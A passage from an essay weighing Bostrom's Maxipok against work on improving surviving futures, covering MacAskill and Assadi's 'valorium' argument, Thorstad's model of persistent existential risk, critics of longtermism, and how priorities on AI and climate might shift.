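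This view could even imply that human survival is bad in expectation. If one solar system is enough to reach the ceiling on value, and humanity could fill about 10²² star systems with suffering, then a chance of more than one in 10²² of that happening outweighs everything good. A defender might answer that people would end lives that weren't worth living, but a torturer could stop them from doing so. Someone who holds this view has no reason to follow Maxipok.

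### Whether the best uses of resources far exceed the rest

Dichotomy could also be true if a few uses of resources are vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If nearly everything else that people are likely to make is less than a thousandth as good, a future without valorium is close to worthless by comparison.

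The value of the future depends on how good the things people are likely to make would be. We can't infer this from the fact that almost every way of arranging matter is worthless. Almost no arrangement of metal is a working car, but General Motors still makes cars.

Some evidence comes from extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the happiness he felt during epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, his claim makes those seconds tens of millions of times better than ordinary ones. Against this, the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. When MacAskill and Assadi asked people informally, most would not accept a 50% chance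 of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though fear of dying might explain this.

All of this concerns human brains, which evolved under unusual pressures. An animal can die within minutes, but nothing else in that time can help its genes nearly as much as death harms them. This may be why humans can feel intense pain more easily than intense joy. Designers could give digital minds quite different capacities for pain and joy. MacAskill and Assadi think nobody knows enough to accept or reject the claim about valorium, which seems right.

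### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, one group might make it while others use their share of space for something else. If the valorium makers held 30% of all resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% would add about one percentage point without preventing any catastrophe. Individuals could also divide their own resources between valorium and other things.

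Dividing resources could make futures more alike, however, if there were enough groups. Suppose 10,000 equal groups each have an independent 30% chance of making valorium. The share that make it will almost certainly be between 28% and 32%, so nearly all surviving futures will be worth about the same. But early decisions could change the 30% chance for every group at once, for example by influencing the values they all start with. The argument from divided resources is strongest if there are only a few large groups and they keep what they first acquire. Whether they keep it depends on whether star systems are easy to defend, which is uncertain.

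MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody should be sure of Dichotomy. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should expect an average improvement of 1% from a reform that makes surviving futures 2% better if Dichotomy is false and no better if it is true. That may still be enough for the reform to compete with safety work.

A defender could reply that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true. If valorium would make the best future a thousand times better than an ordinary one, that possibility might dominate the calculation even if it is very unlikely. But by the same reasoning, a view on which valorium makes the best future a hundred thousand times better would count for even more, unless it was at least a hundred times less likely. The most extreme view would always dominate, and the expected value of the best future could be infinite. This is a serious problem for the reply,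 though it also shows that averaging over moral theories is less straightforward than it looks.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be false. Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", so the fair test is how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people could realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi show that some good actions don't reduce existential risk, but Cotton-Barratt wants practical guidance for finding better actions. He accepts that they make some suggestions, but says they don't show that pursuing these would do more good than following Maxipok.

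He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible, in which most lock-ins that would predictably keep humanity from the best outcomes would make the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Preventing these lock-ins would then already count as reducing existential risk. He allows exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a good civilisation and a useless one.

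The best defence of Maxipok is that the six cases include few lasting effects that are both moderate in size and clearly good or bad. A permanent sadistic dictatorship is clearly bad but probably counts as an existential catastrophe. The dominance of one ordinary country over another might be a moderate change, but nobody knows whether it would be for better or worse. A bad rule for dividing up outer space is a better candidate for an exception.

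Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If falling that far short counts as drastically losing potential, most of the futures he wants to improve are existential catastrophes, and someone following Maxipok would want to improve them too. Forethought avoids this result by reserving "existential catastrophe" for futures roughly as bad as extinction.

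Rival countries may also find Maxipok easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia all have reason to prevent the end of the world, but they would disagree about whose values should shape the future. If one of them tried to steer it, the others could see that as an attempt to take control.

A reader of Forethought's summary replies that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk either. Slowing AI down might make it safer, or it might let less careful developers get ahead. This doesn't make trajectory changes any easier to achieve, but it means Maxipok's supporters can't assume that their own goal is easy to pursue.

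Someone who thinks that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade has no reason to follow Maxipok either. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that such a person follow the narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives, even if AI runs it.

### If another civilisation took humanity's place

The case for concentrating on extinction is also weaker if another species or aliens might eventually replace humanity, as MacAskill argues in his essay on path dependence for Forethought. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, there is a 25% chance that neither would. If the replacements were as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction would be worth 25% of what it first seemed, the same 75% cut as in his example.

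His figure depends on the two chances being independent, but both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose intelligence is equally likely to evolve easily, in which case each kind of replacement has a 90% chance, or with difficulty, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each still has a 50% chance on average. The probability that neither appears is then half of 1% plus half of 81%, or 41%, so the cut is 59%.

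The quality of the replacement matters just as much. With a 75% chance of replacement, the value of preventing extinction changes as follows:

| Value of the replacement, if humanity's future is worth 100 | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 133 | about 0 |
| 150 | −12.5 |

Nobody has evidence to settle which row is right. Most people would presumably favour the first, since they would expect other species to care about different things. MacAskill also notes in *Better Futures* that whatever killed all intelligent life on Earth might leave the planet less habitable, which would make a replacement less likely.

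A 75% cut would change some earlier comparisons. Preventing a one-percentage-point risk of extinction would add 0.25 points instead of 1. The reform that had a 10% chance of lasting and made surviving futures 2% better was worth 0.18 points, so it would still be worth less than preventing the extinction risk, but only by 0.07 points.

The reduction applies only to extinction after which others could take humanity's place. It doesn't apply to an AI takeover, because the AI would plausibly keep aliens out.

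### High risk and a shorter future

The argument for preventing extinction depends on survivors having a long future. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to expect such a future.

Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the coming centuries is

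V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this is 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v and so on, which adds up to 4v. At a risk of 0.1%, it adds up to 999v.

Suppose every century has value v and carries the same existential risk r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. Survival is worth v/r, including the expected value of later centuries, so the cut is worth fr × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether r is 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century's value.

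Trajectory changes are even more sensitive to continuing risk, because an improvement does no good after humanity is gone:

| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Removing this century's risk | A permanent 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 1v | 0.04v |
| 2% | 49v | 1v | 0.49v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1v | about 10v |

If existential risk is 20% per century, an improvement would have to raise the future's value by 25% to be worth as much as removing this century's risk, while at 0.1% per century, a 0.1% improvement would be enough. So people who expect high risk to continue should care less about the long run in general, and even less about its quality.

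Reducing risk becomes more valuable again if humanity is in a time of perils that will soon end. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries like this one. (His text gives 160 at one point, but his table and formula give 16.) A permanent 1% improvement would be worth about 6.4 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut in risk is worth only about a tenth of a century.

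Thorstad doubts that existential risk will end soon. Writers who expect humanity to become wiser rarely explain how that would cut risk by a factor of hundreds. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but he thinks most of the risk comes from new technology, and safety research can itself be dangerous. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also direct one at the Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six from all causes.

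He leaves aside the possibility that matters most for the AI cases, which is that AI will end the dangerous period. Anyone who expects a lock-in to last a million years must think extinction will become very unlikely. That belief is consistent, but the case for AI trajectory changes then depends on two predictions: that AI will make institutions stable and that it will make humanity safe.

### Critics of the framework

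In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (who later led the *Climate Endgame* paper) objected that existential risk research mixes the study of how humanity might die out with a particular ideal of what it should become. Someone who has no wish to settle space or create digital minds might not consider it a catastrophe if humanity never did either. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from such ideals, and a much wider range of people to help decide what to do about the risks. They also worry that people who believe the stakes are enormous could justify dangerous measures, such as mass surveillance.

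Counting trajectory changes makes this criticism harder to avoid. People with very different ideals can agree that extinction is bad, but improving the futures in which humanity survives requires someone to say which are better. MacAskill answers that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. His aim is "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. He adds that people can care about the long run without believing in objective moral facts or thinking that only consequences matter. This answers the charge of imposing a utopia well, but somebody must still decide how long to reflect and which views to include, and a small group of philosophers has no special right to do so.

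Other critics, including the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, object that stories about AI's distant future distract from the harm it does now. Longtermists can reply that people also have duties to the present, as MacAskill accepts, and that some measures help both present and future generations. Limits on police surveillance, for example, protect people today and make a permanent dictatorship harder to establish. But the two priorities still compete for money and attention, and some long-term work, such as research on who should own other galaxies, does not help people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm.

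### What would change for AI and climate work

MacAskill's argument for working on trajectory changes starts from how much better surviving futures could be. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising their quality from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

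These figures measure the size of each problem, not what people can do about it. Work on survival and work on quality would be equally good if the same effort closed 36 times as large a share of the survival gap as of the quality gap. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and concludes only that the two priorities are roughly comparable.

Much of the current work on AI would stay the same, since preventing a hostile takeover matters on either view. But developers would have to care about what their systems value as well as whether they obey. Keeping power spread among several countries and companies would matter more, as would postponing permanent rules for digital minds and space. Some safety measures would look worse. For example, putting all advanced AI under one government might prevent a reckless race, but it would also help that government entrench itself.

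MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. An AI decision with a one-in-fifty chance of making the whole future 5% better or worse would just meet that threshold.

Climate change is a borderline case. Under Maxipok, only its chance of causing an existential catastrophe counts. The highest figure Halstead could reach was about 1 in 1,000, which would just meet the threshold if people could remove the whole risk. Counting lasting damage as well makes a difference only if humanity's future is fairly short. The illustrative loss of 5% for 10,000 years would meet the threshold only if humanity lasted no more than 500,000 years, and the illustrative species loss only if it lasted no more than 10 million. Someone working on climate change for the sake of trajectory impact should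 therefore focus more on protecting species and less on damage that later people could repair. Most of the case for cutting emissions still comes from the harm to people over the next few centuries, which doesn't depend on this debate.

### How priorities have moved

A decade ago, longtermists who worried about AI mostly feared that it would kill everyone. Many now put more weight on dangers that people would survive, especially a small group taking power. In February 2026, MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a meeting called the Existential Security Summit and asked where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. Digital minds' welfare and rights came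 seventh, and space governance came last on the list of nine, which did not include climate change.

The sample was tiny, and the people who chose to answer may not have been typical even of those at the meeting. Longtermists give substantive reasons for the change. AI systems understand human intentions better than many had feared. Progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to see what AI could do for them, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. American politics also looks less able to restrain a power grab than it once did.

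Two other factors may also have contributed, though neither makes lasting influence easier to predict. Conflicts at AI companies made the danger of ambitious executives vivid, and a concern about concentrated power is easier to share with people who don't think about the far future.

MacAskill has estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of its civilisation. He accepts that the second figure would be lower if it counted only changes whose direction people could predict. He also estimates that longtermists still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of human power.
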